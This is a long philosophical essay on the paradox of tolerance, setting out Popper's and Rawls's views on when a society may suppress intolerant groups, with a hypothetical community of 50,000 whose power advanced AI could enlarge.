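# The Paradox of Tolerance and Intolerant Communities with Advanced AI

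## What toleration is and how it can undermine itself

The paradox of tolerance is the claim that unlimited tolerance leads to the disappearance of tolerance. A society that tolerates everyone also tolerates people who would not tolerate others, and if those people gain power, they can end the tolerance that protected them. The philosopher Karl Popper named the problem in 1945, and John Rawls discussed it in 1971 using the example of an intolerant religious sect. Both concluded that a tolerant society may sometimes stop tolerating a group to survive, and much of the debate since then has been about when it may do so.

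Popper and Rawls had in mind movements that depend on people. To take over a country, such a movement needs soldiers, police officers, clerks and informers, and it has to persuade or frighten them into serving. Advanced AI could remove that need. The term here means AI that can do most of the work, including research, policing and fighting, for which a group now needs many willing people. Whether Popper's and Rawls's answers would still hold depends partly on what toleration is, and philosophers use the word more narrowly than most people do.

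### Objection, power and a reason to hold back

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration*, a person tolerates something when they judge it negatively, have the power to stop it, and deliberately choose not to. Andrew Jason Cohen's *Defining Toleration* gives the example of someone throwing a ball against your wall. If the noise annoys you and you could stop it, but you don't because you think children need somewhere to play, you are tolerating the game.

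You can only tolerate something you object to. Cohen points out that if you walk past a baseball game that does not interest you, you are indifferent to it. Approval is even further from toleration. Cohen remarks in an encyclopedia entry, *Toleration* (2013), that nobody would describe lovers of Brahms as tolerating his music. Indifference and approval can both be better than toleration. Bernard Williams, in *Toleration, a Political or Moral Question?* (1996), imagines a gay couple who learn that the other residents of their building "tolerate" them. They would probably feel insulted, since the word implies that the neighbours see something to object to.

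The power condition is more disputed. A slave who bears his master's cruelty is enduring it rather than tolerating it, because he has no choice. But for Cohen, a tolerant person need only believe that they could interfere. Rainer Forst's *Toleration*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, goes further and allows that a powerless minority can be tolerant, provided it would not suppress others if it had the power to. Forst's version seems right, and by the same reasoning a weak group can be intolerant because of what it would do with power. From here on, "intolerant community" means a group that would deny others the equal freedom to live by their own values if it had the power.

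Holding back counts as toleration only when it is done for certain reasons. Cohen rules out laziness and fear. Williams denies that people are tolerant when they leave a rival group alone because the balance of power is too delicate to disturb. For Williams, a tolerant person believes that the others have a right to hold and express their views. Other writers accept a wider range of reasons, including peace, kindness, and modesty about one's own judgement. The reason also helps determine where toleration stops. Forst calls toleration a "normatively dependent concept", meaning that the concept alone doesn't determine what to tolerate and some further value is needed. A person who tolerates for the sake of peace will stop at a different point from one who tolerates out of respect for other people's choices.

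"Toleration" is the act of holding back, while "tolerance" is an attitude, and one can exist without the other. A man may hate his neighbour's religion and still tolerate it by not interfering with it.

### Why toleration is difficult

In *The Difficulty of Tolerance* (1996), T. M. Scanlon concludes that even a secular liberal gives something up by being tolerant. Religion is of no personal importance to him, and he starts from the thought that he loses nothing by letting others worship as they like, so long as they leave him alone.

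Scanlon's reason is that a society has an informal politics besides the formal one of votes and laws. People gradually change what kind of society they live in by setting examples, raising children, making converts, and competing for recognition in popular culture. Toleration means accepting that every member is equally entitled to take part in that process, and therefore that society may change in ways one dislikes. Scanlon would be very unhappy in a country where almost everyone had become deeply religious and religion ran through all public discussion, even if the constitution still fully protected unbelievers. Scanlon thinks it is perfectly legitimate to want to prevent such a change, but objectionable to try to prevent it by controlling how other individuals live.

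Scanlon argues that the risk is worth accepting because intolerance spoils one's relation to fellow citizens. If people count as full members of society only while they agree with me about how to live, then we are rival groups on the same territory. The problem is most personal with one's own children, who belong to the society as fully as their parents do but may want a different one. An intolerant parent has to make the children's standing conditional on agreement.

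Scanlon argues that stopping intolerant people from acting on their beliefs is not itself intolerant, since the people they would persecute have a right to protection. Nor is it intolerant for a state to teach tolerance in its schools. Whether to silence intolerant people is a harder question. If a group says that certain people must leave the country or be eliminated, it seems too much to ask its targets to treat this as one more point of view with an equal claim to a hearing. Scanlon answers that the people who hold the view have that claim as fellow citizens, even though the view itself does not. This is a substantive answer, but it requires unusual self-control from the people under threat, as Scanlon acknowledges.

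### Four kinds of intolerance

"Intolerance" covers several things that call for different responses.

- **Belief.** A woman thinks the religion next door ought to be illegal and keeps the thought to herself. Spinoza argued in 1670 that a state cannot effectively control thought and should concern itself with actions, and most later defenders of toleration have kept some version of that distinction.
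- **Preaching.** She now tries to persuade others that the religion ought to be illegal. This is Scanlon's hard case.
- **Practice among a group's own members.** A church expels doubters, or forbids its members to marry outsiders. Some of this is harmless and even necessary. Religious groups would lose their point, as Scanlon observes, if they had to include just anyone. Much depends on whether an unhappy member can in fact leave.
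- **Coercion of outsiders.** Members of the church burn down the temple next door, or win office and pass a law that closes it. The second counts as much as the first.

A society can remain tolerant even if it contains groups that hold and preach a great deal of intolerance and impose it on their own members, because outsiders keep their freedom. The paradox is sharpest when a group coerces outsiders, which takes that freedom away. A society that leaves such a group alone abandons the people it coerces, and if the coercion spreads far enough, nobody will be free to tolerate anyone.

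A society could prohibit coercion and tolerate everything else. Ordinary criminal law does roughly this, and it works against a group that burns one temple. But a society cannot use the police against a movement that already commands them. If it waits for large-scale coercion, it may act too late. If it acts earlier, it has to move against belief, preaching or private practice, which are the things it has most reason to tolerate.

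### The argument in four steps

The paradox can now be put as a short argument.

1. An intolerant community that a society tolerates may gain power over that society.
2. In power, it will end toleration.
3. So a society that wants toleration to last needs an exception: a permission to stop tolerating a group because it threatens toleration itself.
4. But those who apply the exception can abuse it, and turn it against groups that threaten nobody.

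Another puzzle, which often goes by a similar name, is how it can be right to put up with what one thinks is wrong. The fairly standard answer is that a stronger commitment, for example to other people's autonomy, can override a person's strong reaction against something. The four steps above would remain a problem even for someone who found that answer completely satisfying.

The argument is not a logical contradiction either. Cohen argues that a liberal state can suppress militant anti-liberals and remain liberal, because every regime tolerates some things and forbids others according to its own principles. A Christian state that forbids polygamy does not become less Christian by enforcing the ban, and a liberal state does not become less liberal by forbidding people to impose their way of life on others. This answers the charge that a liberal state defeats itself either way, because tolerating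 such groups makes room for the end of liberalism and suppressing them is illiberal. I think Cohen's reply resolves the logical problem. It does not help with the practical problem of deciding which groups are dangerous and how early to act against them.

The argument is weakest in the step from (1) and (2) to (3). Almost any group "may" gain power, in the sense that it is not impossible. If that were enough to justify suppression, the exception would cover everyone with illiberal opinions, and the abuse described in (4) would follow at once. The exception is justified only if the danger is likely enough or bad enough, and milder measures such as argument and ordinary policing are insufficient. Step (2) is also questionable, since groups sometimes become more moderate when they have to govern people unlike themselves.

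Step (4) has many historical precedents. John Locke's *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), a founding text on toleration, refused it to Catholics, whom Locke considered loyal to a foreign authority, and to atheists, whom he thought nobody could trust. Hardly anyone today considers atheists a threat to social order. They were a false positive, a harmless group wrongly judged a threat and restricted. Forst calls the slogan "no toleration of the intolerant" potentially dangerous because the people who apply the label are often one-sided and intolerant themselves.

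Forst distinguishes refusing toleration as a norm from refusing to tolerate that refusal. This answers critics who conclude that every boundary of toleration is one more arbitrary act of intolerance, so that toleration ends as soon as somebody defines it. Forst is right that a limit can be justified, but it may still be hard to apply, and there are political reasons to expect people to apply it badly. Scanlon notes that an accusation of intolerance is "a powerful political coin". In the early 1970s, protesters demanded that American universities cancel speeches by researchers on IQ. The protests made the researchers far better known, so they failed to limit the researchers' audience. But they also won the protesters a wider hearing, so the demand was sensible as a strategy, whether or not it would make a good rule.

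### A community of 50,000

Imagine, as a running example, a community of 50,000 people in a country of 50 million. Its members believe that only one way of life is right, and that they would have a duty to end all others if they ever had the means, by persuasion where that worked and by force where it did not. Suppose the leaders say this openly and mean it. Real groups are rarely so candid, and outsiders often misread them, but it is useful to begin with a case where nobody doubts what the community wants.

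Today the community's members live mostly in a few small towns, where they farm, trade and run their own schools. They pay their taxes and obey the law. They publish and preach, and gain about as many converts as they lose. They shun people who leave but do not stop them from leaving. They have no stock of weapons and do not plan to acquire one. So the community is intolerant in its beliefs and preaching, and to some extent towards its own members, but it does not coerce outsiders.

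By the definition above, this community is not tolerating its neighbours. It objects to them, but it lacks the power to suppress them and would use that power if it had it. Its peacefulness is the kind Williams had in mind, which rests on the balance of power. That balance is very secure, since even if every member became a police officer, each would have about a thousand people to control. Step (1) of the argument is therefore close to false for this community, and on these facts the case for suppressing it is very weak.

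Advanced AI could change what the community is able to do even if its beliefs stay the same. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that automation could reduce the value of human labour and empower small groups that have large AI workforces. Everyone else's security has so far depended on the number of believers, but if this happened, that number would no longer be a good guide to what the believers could do.

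Value lock-in is an outcome in which one set of values comes to rule and can no longer be changed. *What is lock-in?* quotes a broader definition, under which any property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Moral diversity is the presence of many different value systems among those who shape the future. *The value of moral diversity*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, measures it among the people who hold power. By that measure, a country where many ways of life survived only by permission of a single ruler would have very little moral diversity. If the community of 50,000 won and then locked in its values, its neighbours would lose their freedom, and their descendants would have no chance to win it back.

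## Popper's test: argument first, force if argument is refused

Popper addresses how early to act against an intolerant movement in one paragraph of an endnote, note 4 to chapter 7 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. He wrote the book in New Zealand during the Second World War, after leaving Vienna in 1937. Most of the paragraph supports a fairly clear test of when a society may suppress a movement. The last sentence seems to allow much more, and readers disagree about how to reconcile it with the rest.

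### The paradoxes of freedom and democracy

The book's first volume attacks Plato as an enemy of free societies, and chapter 7 is about his belief that the wise should rule. In the same note, available online as *Karl Popper on the Paradoxes of Tolerance and Democracy*, Popper discusses two other paradoxes that bear on that belief.

According to the paradox of freedom, unrestrained freedom leads to very great restraint, because it leaves bullies free to enslave the meek. Popper found a version of this in Plato's *Republic*, which argues that too much freedom turns a democracy into a tyranny. Plato took this as an argument against freedom. Popper agreed that the difficulty was real, but concluded instead that laws should protect everyone's freedom from the strong.

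The paradox of democracy is that a majority may vote for a tyrant. *Popper's Paradox of Democracy* (Rijpkema, 2012) describes it as the least known of the three. Someone who believes that the majority should always rule must then accept a ruler who will end majority rule. Popper read Plato's criticism of democracy as pointing to this problem, and credited Leonard Nelson with first suggesting that majority rule can contradict itself. But Nelson had kept Plato's principle of leadership, and Popper thought he had missed that the argument applies to any theory that gives somebody unlimited authority. For example, if the wisest man should rule, he may wisely decide that somebody else should, so Plato's ideal state has the same problem as democracy. Popper therefore proposed replacing the question "Who should rule?" with the question of how institutions can stop bad rulers from doing too much damage.

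Popper does not trace the paradox of tolerance to Plato. He thinks people can easily avoid all three paradoxes by demanding a government that treats citizens as equals and protects them, tolerates everyone who is prepared to tolerate others in return, and answers to the public. He considers voting the best way to control such a government, though not an infallible one. Voting gives nobody unlimited authority, so a majority has no right to hand the country to a tyrant.

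### The paragraph on tolerance

Popper first claims that unlimited tolerance must lead to the disappearance of tolerance. He explains that if a society extends unlimited tolerance to the intolerant, and is not prepared to defend itself against their attacks, they will destroy the tolerant, and tolerance with them. This explanation is weaker than the claim, because it applies only to societies that are also unprepared to defend themselves. A society could let intolerant people speak and organise, and still use its police and army against them if they attacked. So far, Popper has shown only that a tolerant society needs some defence, which might not include silencing anyone.

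Popper turns to speech in the third sentence, where he says he does not mean that we should always suppress the expression of intolerant philosophies. He thinks suppression would be "most unwise" as long as we can counter them by rational argument and public opinion keeps them in check. He calls it unwise rather than unjust, and he does not say here that intolerant people have a right to speak.

Popper then says we should claim the right to suppress intolerant philosophies "if necessary even by force", because the people who hold them may turn out to be unwilling to argue. They may denounce all argument from the start, forbid their followers to listen to it on the ground that it is deceptive, and teach them to answer it with "fists or pistols". He does not require that anyone has already used violence, since teaching people to use it is enough. But he only asks us to *claim* the right to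 use force, which a society can do without using it.

Popper concludes that we should claim, in the name of tolerance, the right not to tolerate the intolerant. In the sixth and last sentence, he adds that any movement that preaches intolerance "places itself outside the law", and that incitement to intolerance and persecution should be a crime in the same way as incitement to murder, kidnapping, or the revival of the slave trade.

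Without that last sentence, the test would be that a society should leave a movement alone if argument and public opinion can hold it in check. The society would be allowed to suppress a movement that refuses argument and teaches its followers to answer with violence, by force if nothing milder works. Refusing argument matters here because it shows that the mildest remedy will fail.

The last sentence is hard to reconcile with this. Suppose a party wants to outlaw a minority religion, but its leaders write scholarly books, debate anyone who asks, and tell their followers never to use violence. Suppressing the party would be most unwise by the test, yet the last sentence puts it outside the law because it preaches intolerance.

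### The narrow reading and the broad reading

On the narrow reading, Popper would use force only against movements that refuse argument and turn to violence. Kuznicki defends this reading in *On the Paradox of Tolerance*. He argues that a liberal society first tries debate, voting and laws that let people hold odious beliefs, and that it uses violence rarely and only in defence. He finds nothing in the passage to justify laws against hate speech. He adds that in the rest of the book Popper sets out intolerant ideas at length and answers them with arguments, and considers force only in a note.

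This is good evidence about Popper's temperament, but Kuznicki's quotation of the paragraph stops just before the last sentence, which is the main evidence against Kuznicki's reading. Kuznicki also holds that intolerance is warranted only when we already face fists and pistols, but Popper's wording allows it earlier. The broad reading has also benefited from an omission. James Kierstead and Brian Boyd point out in Open Inquiry's *The Limits of Toleration* that a cartoon that made the paradox famous on social media leaves out the sentences about rational argument and about fists and pistols.

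Other defenders of the narrow reading do address the last sentence. Mounk, in *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant*, which is mainly a case against censorship, takes "incitement to intolerance and persecution" to involve violence or at least the threat of it. Kierstead and Boyd observe that Popper's examples of murder, kidnapping and slavery are all extreme forms of violence. If Popper had wanted to ban offensive speech, these would have been odd examples to choose over insult or group libel.

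The broad reading takes the last sentence literally. Kierstead and Boyd report a version of it by the journalist Will Harvie, who argued in *The Dominion Post* in 2019 that Popper would have banned incitement as well as violence. The text supports this reading more than the narrow readers allow. Popper refers to "any movement preaching intolerance", without requiring that the movement has refused to argue. His slave trade example also differs from murder and kidnapping, because someone who wanted to revive the trade would have to change the law, and could campaign for that peacefully, in newspapers and in parliament. Popper would apparently treat that campaign as a crime. If so, he should say the same of a party that campaigns peacefully to outlaw a religion.

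Even the broad reading does not cover people who merely dislike a group or say rude things about it. It is also much narrower than the exception the philosopher Herbert Marcuse proposed twenty years later in *Repressive Tolerance* (1965).

One way to reconcile the two readings is to separate what the law may forbid from when a government should enforce it. Intolerant movements would have no legal right to toleration, but a sensible government would leave them alone while argument was working. This fits Popper's talk of claiming a right and his choice of the word "unwise", but not his comparison with incitement to murder, which governments do not ignore just because argument is working against it. It would also be risky, because if preaching intolerance is a crime that the government usually overlooks, whoever is in office can choose which preachers to prosecute. Popper wanted institutions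 that limit the damage bad rulers can do, so he had reason to dislike that. He probably did not have a single worked-out rule in mind.

### What Popper said later

Popper returned to the topic several times, although Mounk writes that he barely did. Kierstead and Boyd have collected many of the passages from his essays, lectures and letters. One is a 1978 letter to an editor at Routledge, his publisher, who wanted to reprint part of the note. Popper insisted that the whole paragraph be quoted, because he had proposed the paradox "only incidentally and not as my main statement about tolerance".

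Popper's earliest substantial return to the subject is *Utopia and Violence*, an address he gave in Brussels in June 1947 and first published in *The Hibbert Journal* in 1948. *Offprints and dependent publications* (Hainscho, 2025), an index to part of the Popper archive, lists his own annotated copy. In the address, Popper says that you cannot have a rational discussion with a man who would rather shoot you than be convinced by you, and that tolerance has the same kind of limit. He says we must not accept "without qualification" the principle of tolerating everyone who is intolerant, so he leaves room for tolerating some of them.

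In a 1963 lecture in Delhi, "The Open Society and the Democratic State", Popper described a community in the Indian jungle that held all life sacred, including that of tigers, and disappeared because the tigers did not spare its members in return. He also said that a guarantee of free opinion should not cover people who "seriously propagate intolerance or violence". Kierstead and Boyd think that "or violence" explains what he meant by intolerance. That is possible, but "or" more naturally means that propagating either one is enough to lose that guarantee, which favours the broad reading.

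The 1981 essay "On Toleration", included in the 2008 collection *After the Open Society*, is the best candidate for Popper's main statement. Much of it supports the narrow reading. Popper writes that our duty to tolerate an intolerant minority ends when it begins to act violently, and that such groups should be free to publish their theories as rational proposals. But he also calls it mistaken and dangerous to think we must tolerate anything short of a violent act. He adds that we need not tolerate even the threat of intolerance, and must not tolerate it once the threat is getting serious. Kierstead and Boyd take him to mean credible threats of violence, and they may well be right, though he wrote "intolerance".

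Popper made a similar argument in a lecture in Tübingen the same year. It appeared in German in *Toleranz* (1982), a volume of university speeches, and is available as *Duldsamkeit und intellektuelle Verantwortlichkeit* (1982). He argues that if we grant intolerance a legal claim to toleration, we destroy both tolerance and the constitutional state, and he gives the Weimar Republic as the example. A state can deny a movement that claim without prosecuting it, so this passage fits the view that Popper wanted a power held in reserve. But his exact wording is weak evidence, because a few lines later he says that intellectuals should no longer tolerate obscure and pompous writing, and he presumably did not mean that the law should punish it.

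Popper's private letters are milder. In 1971 he told the biochemist Jacques Monod that we must be tolerant even towards what we regard as "a basically dangerous lie". In 1980 he suggested to the humanist Paul Kurtz that the openly intolerant parts of a religion are perhaps best fought by respecting its tolerant parts.

These remarks make it very hard to cite Popper in support of banning speech because it offends or hurts people. They do not settle whether a movement commits a crime when it peacefully preaches persecution. The narrow reading fits more of the remarks, but the Delhi lecture and the sentence about threats count against it. What Popper wrote in 1981 is also weak evidence of what he meant in 1945.

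### The test applied to the community of 50,000

The imaginary community of 50,000 has no advanced AI today. Its members preach a duty to end all other ways of life if they ever have the means, but they are unarmed and do not coerce outsiders.

By Popper's test, suppressing the community would be most unwise. Its members take part in argument, and public opinion holds them in check because they need converts to grow. Advanced AI could end that dependence. The community doesn't teach children to hit unbelievers, but it does teach that force will be right one day, and a strict reader might call this teaching people to answer arguments with pistols at a later date. But that day depends on a power the community doesn't have and isn't seeking, so using force against it now would prevent nothing.

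The other parts of the note give different results. Popper wanted a government that tolerates everyone who is prepared to reciprocate. The community openly is not, so his government would not have to tolerate it. On the broad reading of the note's last sentence, the community's preachers are criminals because they tell their followers that persecuting others is a duty. They could go to prison for a doctrine that nobody is in a position to act on. This seems to me a good reason to prefer the test to the last sentence, whichever Popper would have chosen.

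Popper's test leaves unclear how much refusal of argument is enough to justify force. In *Utopia and Violence* Popper describes a reasonable person as someone who is ready to be convinced as well as to convince. Few committed believers of any kind would meet that standard, so he cannot have meant that falling short of it is enough. Suppose the community's schools banned all outside books on the grounds that outsiders' arguments were deceptive. That is one of the warning signs in the note, but strict religious orders have had similar rules and threatened nobody. A movement can also argue and use violence at the same time. The Nazis published newspapers, fought elections and made speeches in parliament while their stormtroopers beat people in the streets. A government that waited for such a movement to stop arguing would wait much too long. The test therefore has to depend mainly on violence,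 or serious preparation for it.

Public opinion is also an uncertain safeguard. It restrains an unpopular movement but fails once the movement becomes popular, and by then those who want to suppress it may be a minority themselves. In "On Toleration" Popper says we must not submit to a party that conspires to abolish democracy, even if it has won a majority. He had the Nazis in mind, although they never won a majority in a free election and had about 37 per cent of the vote in July 1932. His principle is defensible, but it lets a minority overrule most voters if the minority itself judges that they have chosen a tyrant.

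So it matters who judges. Popper's "we" in the note is the tolerant, who are one side in the dispute. He knew this was unsatisfactory. In the Brussels address he says that nobody is a good judge in a case to which he is a party, and he asks for national and international institutions to tell aggression from resistance to aggression. For the community of 50,000, this would mean that frightened neighbours should not decide its fate, and that a court would do better. But such an institution works best when somebody has already attacked. Popper does not explain how it should judge a movement that has only said what it would do with power.

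Popper also does not say when toleration should resume. Kuznicki adds that a liberal society should return to a more civilised state as soon as it can, which fits the spirit of Popper's note but is not in its text. By the logic of the test, force is no longer justified once the movement is willing to argue again and stops teaching violence. But a banned movement has trouble showing that it has changed, because the ban has closed its newspapers and broken up its meetings. To find out whether the movement has changed, a government would have to leave its members some way to speak in public while suppressing it.

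## Rawls's intolerant sect and the security condition

Popper left open how a society should treat a movement that has only announced what it would do with power. In *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition 1999, first published 1971), John Rawls argues that such a movement should be left alone as long as the society's free institutions are secure. His example is an intolerant religious sect, but he thinks the argument also applies, with some changes, to political parties whose doctrines commit them to suppressing constitutional liberties once they have power.

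Rawls asks whether an intolerant sect may complain if others do not tolerate it, when the tolerant may refuse to tolerate it, and what their aim should be if they refuse. Most of his argument depends on separating the question about complaint from the question about suppression.

### What counts as evidence of danger

Rawls tests principles of justice by asking whether people would agree to them in an "original position", an imaginary meeting where nobody knows their own religion, class or talents. They know that they may have deep convictions, but not which ones. A rule that favoured one religion could therefore disadvantage them, so Rawls expects them to choose equal liberty of conscience.

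They would also accept a limit on this liberty. In section 34, Rawls allows a government to restrict it to protect public order and security, because disorder endangers everybody's liberty. Persecutors have often appealed to public order too, so he adds a rule of evidence. The government must base its expectation of harm on observation and ways of reasoning that everybody can accept, and the harm must be "reasonably certain or imminent". Possible harm is not enough, and in some cases even probable harm is not.

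Rawls applies the rule to some famous arguments for persecution. Thomas Aquinas reasoned that if a state may execute people who forge money, it may certainly execute heretics, who corrupt the faith on which the life of the soul depends. Nobody could establish that premise by commonly accepted reasoning, so Rawls rules the argument out. Rousseau thought that people could not live in peace with neighbours they regarded as damned, so he would not tolerate religions that denied salvation to outsiders. Rawls replies that experience has not confirmed this claim about how people behave. He thinks Locke's refusal to tolerate Catholics and atheists rested on a claim of the same kind. Locke and Rousseau were wrong about the facts, but their claims, unlike Aquinas's, could be disputed with evidence.

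The rule might not have stopped Locke, who presumably thought the danger from atheists was obvious to everyone. But it would have let atheists answer him by pointing to atheists who kept their promises.

### Why the sect cannot complain

On Rawls's account, a complaint appeals to a principle that both sides accept. People who would ban other religions if they had the power do not accept equal liberty, so they cannot appeal to it when somebody bans theirs.

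A member of the sect might deny that he is asking for special treatment. His principle is that everyone should obey God and accept the truth, and he applies it to himself as strictly as to anyone else. Rawls concedes that this principle is perfectly general, but replies that it does not settle who has the authority to say what God wants. People who accept the principle can still disagree about that, and nobody in the original position would let someone else decide.

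This shows that the sect's principle cannot regulate disputes between religions, but it is less clear that the sect is left with no complaint at all. Rawls starts from the principles a person actually acknowledges, but his reply relies on principles the person would acknowledge in an imaginary position, and a believer may think that position has no bearing on God's commands. This doubt matters little, because Rawls goes on to argue that even if the sect had no complaint, the tolerant would not gain a right to suppress it.

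Rawls argues that it is unjust to deny anyone equal liberty without sufficient reason, whether or not the victim is entitled to complain. Similarly, burgling a burglar's house is still a crime, and his neighbours may object to it even if he is in no position to. Other citizens may object on their own account because they have a duty to uphold a just constitution, and other people's willingness to act unjustly does not release them from that duty. An entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon* describes inferring "we may suppress them" from "they cannot complain" as a fallacy that Rawls found behind a widely held view.

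The burglar comparison understates the problem because a sect is made up of many people. The imaginary community of 50,000 includes children, and probably some private doubters, who have never rejected equal liberty. A ban on its schools or newspapers would affect them too, and they could justly complain even under the strictest version of Rawls's rule.

### The security condition

People in the original position would not give up the right to protect themselves, so Rawls thinks justice cannot require citizens to stand by while others destroy the basis of their existence. This argument covers a sect that is already attacking, but a sect that poses no immediate danger to anyone's liberty is a harder case. Under Rawls's security condition, citizens should restrict an intolerant sect's freedom only when they believe, "sincerely and with reason", that their own security and that of the institutions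 of liberty are in danger.

The word "sincerely" rules out pretexts, so a government that banned a sect to win votes would violate the condition even if the sect were dangerous. "With reason" presumably means that the rule of evidence from section 34 applies, though Rawls does not repeat it. He also says that restriction must be necessary to preserve equal liberty. Danger to either the citizens or the institutions could in principle meet the condition, but while the courts and police are working, they can usually protect citizens from a violent sect by enforcing the ordinary law. The condition governs whether the state may restrict the sect's own liberty, since Rawls always allows the state to make the intolerant respect other people's liberty.

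Rawls is less clear about how likely the danger must be. In section 34 the harm must be reasonably certain or imminent, but section 35 refers to "considerable risks". Suppose everyone who has studied a sect agrees that it has a one in ten chance of seizing power within a decade. That is a considerable risk, but the seizure is neither imminent nor reasonably certain. One could reconcile the passages by requiring reasonable certainty that the risk exists, rather than that the harm will happen. This reading would permit earlier action than section 34 seems to allow, and Rawls does not say whether he would accept it.

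The community of 50,000 is an easy case on any of these readings. Its aims are not in doubt, but it has no means of achieving them, so the security condition is not met. Popper would have called suppressing the community unwise, and Rawls would also have called it unjust.

When the condition is met, Rawls allows restricting the sect only to preserve a just constitution with equal liberties, not to maximise liberty. Suppose closing the community's newspaper would calm its neighbours, and everyone else would then speak and travel more freely. Rawls would forbid closing it even if the total amount of liberty rose. He also says that only the liberty of the intolerant may be limited, so a government may not suspend everybody's rights to deal with one sect. In section 34 he allows restrictions that prevent "an even greater loss of liberty", which sounds like maximising. The passages are consistent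 if he means the loss that the restricted group would inflict by destroying equal liberty.

### How free institutions may win over the sect

Rawls is confident that restriction will seldom be necessary, because he expects tolerance to change the sect. He argues that when a just constitution protects people's liberties and they benefit from it, they will become loyal to it over time, other things being equal. An intolerant sect that enjoys freedom of worship may therefore come to value it for others.

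Rawls attaches two conditions to this prediction. The sect must be "not so strong initially that it can impose its will straightway", and it must not "grow so rapidly that the psychological principle has no time to take hold". He says a sect that meets both "will tend to" lose its intolerance, but one that is too strong or growing too fast may not. Both conditions concern the sect's power, which advanced AI could change.

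If a sect is too strong or growing too fast, Rawls says, the society faces "a practical dilemma which philosophy alone cannot resolve", and what it should do depends on the circumstances. The provisos cover only when citizens can no longer count on free institutions to moderate a sect, not when they may suppress it. A fast-growing sect might stop growing, or become milder for some reason other than gratitude to the constitution. Citizens still have to meet the security condition before they restrict it.

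The prediction also assumes what Rawls calls a well-ordered society, whose citizens accept his principles of justice and whose institutions largely satisfy them. A sect that the police harass has less reason to be grateful. Even in a just society, a sect with its own towns and schools may experience the constitution mainly as a distant source of taxes.

In *Militant Intolerant People* (2010), Vicente Medina calls the prediction "an empirically dubious assumption". Medina thinks a group whose message fails to attract the majority will probably stay on the fringe, where alienation could make it more radical. Medina also cites the Weimar Republic and the Second Spanish Republic, where extremist groups used political freedom to help bring down democracy.

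The worry about fringe groups is serious because they are weak and grow slowly, which makes them the groups Rawls expects to soften. Whether they do is an empirical question. Weimar is a weaker counterexample, because Germany in the 1920s was hardly a well-ordered society and the Nazis grew faster than Rawls's proviso allows, from under 3 per cent of the vote in May 1928 to about 18 per cent in September 1930. But if his prediction does not apply to unjust societies or to movements that spread quickly, it offers little reassurance about the cases that frighten people most.

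### Political speech and constitutional crisis

Rawls later set a stricter standard for restricting political speech. In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (a 1981 lecture, published in a much longer version in 1982), he argues that a free society must fully protect "subversive advocacy", meaning political doctrines that call for revolution or the unlawful use of force. He would restrict such speech only where a speaker aims to incite imminent lawless force and is likely to succeed, which is the test the US Supreme Court adopted in 1969.

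Rawls argues that revolutionaries give reasons. They say that the basic institutions of their society are unjust, and citizens need to hear this to judge whether it is true. If many people start to listen, a wise government would take it as a warning that a significant group finds the institutions oppressive and has given up on other remedies. Rawls also denies that advocacy alone could bring down a reasonably well-governed democracy.

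He then considers whether a grave enough danger could justify going further. American judges once asked whether the gravity of an evil, discounted by its improbability, justified restricting speech. Rawls objects that this makes free speech one item in a calculation of social advantage, so that even a distant evil could justify censorship if it was bad and probable enough. He instead requires "a constitutional crisis of the requisite kind", in which free political institutions cannot operate effectively or take the steps needed to preserve themselves. Even an emergency that threatens to destroy the state is not enough by itself.

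This test is extremely demanding. Rawls points out that the United States held free elections during its civil war, and concludes that no such crisis existed then or at any other time in American history. Eugene Debs, a socialist who had run for president four times, was sentenced to ten years in prison for a speech against the First World War, and nothing could have justified that sentence under Rawls's test. Rawls says that in a well-governed democracy, freedom to discuss political and social justice would seem to be absolute for practical purposes.

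The test applies to speech. Rawls does not say it replaces the security condition for a sect's other conduct, and the two can work together. A government that reasonably feared a sect might break up its private militia but let it go on preaching because parliament and the courts still functioned.

Medina finds it incongruous to allow restrictions on incitement to imminent violence while also requiring a constitutional crisis before restricting political speech. A man who urges an angry crowd to burn down a house creates no constitutional crisis, so it may seem that Rawls must protect his speech. Rawls can probably answer this objection, because he says the state may restrict speech once it is closely enough connected with force, as this man's speech is. The crisis test applies to speech without that close connection, such as a sermon that calls for holy war someday.

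Medina is more persuasive about timing. Preachers could spread such sermons for years and do lasting damage to a democracy before any crisis began. A party can also come to power through elections, and the institutions may work well until it does. By the time they stop working, nobody may be left who can use the exception to protect them. Medina prefers the American practice of balancing speech against other constitutional values, under which the country has come through a civil war, two world wars and the attacks of 11 September 2001 without abandoning democracy. Rawls had looked at much of the same history and judged that some of the restrictions contributed nothing. The country might have survived with or without them, so its survival doesn't show whether Medina or Rawls is right.

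### Containing unreasonable doctrines

By the time of *Political Liberalism* (1993, expanded edition 2005), Rawls was less hopeful that intolerance would disappear. He had come to think that free institutions will always produce disagreement about religion and morality. Most of this disagreement is reasonable, meaning roughly that the people who disagree still accept one another as free and equal citizens and will cooperate on fair terms. But some doctrines reject democratic freedoms, and he says their presence is, or seems to be, a permanent fact of life. He can still hold that particular sects tend to become more tolerant, as long as new intolerant ones keep appearing.

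Rawls says that society must contain unreasonable doctrines, "like war and disease", so that they do not overturn political justice. In *Political Liberalism and the Preventive Containment of Unreasonable Beliefs and Behavior*, Pennanen finds that Rawls uses "contain" this way in only a handful of paragraphs and explains it in none of them. In a footnote to *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), reprinted in the expanded edition of *Political Liberalism*, Rawls says that the principles of justice determine how far a society tolerates unreasonable doctrines. If so, the security condition and the crisis test still apply, and containment gives the government no new powers, such as the power to suppress a doctrine before it spreads, which the comparison with disease might suggest. Rawls also says in this essay that political liberalism "does not engage" people who see politics as a struggle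 to win the world for the whole truth. He means that it does not try to justify itself to them, which does not imply silencing them.

Jonathan Quong would allow the state to act earlier, according to Pennanen's account of his book *Liberalism Without Perfection* (2011). Quong wants containment to restrict the spread of ideas that deny that citizens are free and equal, that society should be a fair system of cooperation, or that reasonable people will disagree about how to live. He thinks a government needs extremely compelling reasons to restrict basic rights and should consider how real the threat is. Reclusive groups like the Amish pose little threat in his view, while politically active ones pose more. But he would sometimes permit intervention in a harmless group's schools, because an illiberal education may damage the children's capacity for a sense of justice.

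Quong's most controversial claim is that nobody has a right to be unreasonable. In *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, an interview with Richard Marshall, he explains that unreasonable citizens keep the same entitlements as everyone else, but that these do not protect acts aimed at rejecting fair cooperation between equals. In his view, neo-Nazis who march to deny other citizens' equal standing have no more right to do so than thieves have to steal. He would still be very wary of letting the state stop the march, because governments abuse such powers.

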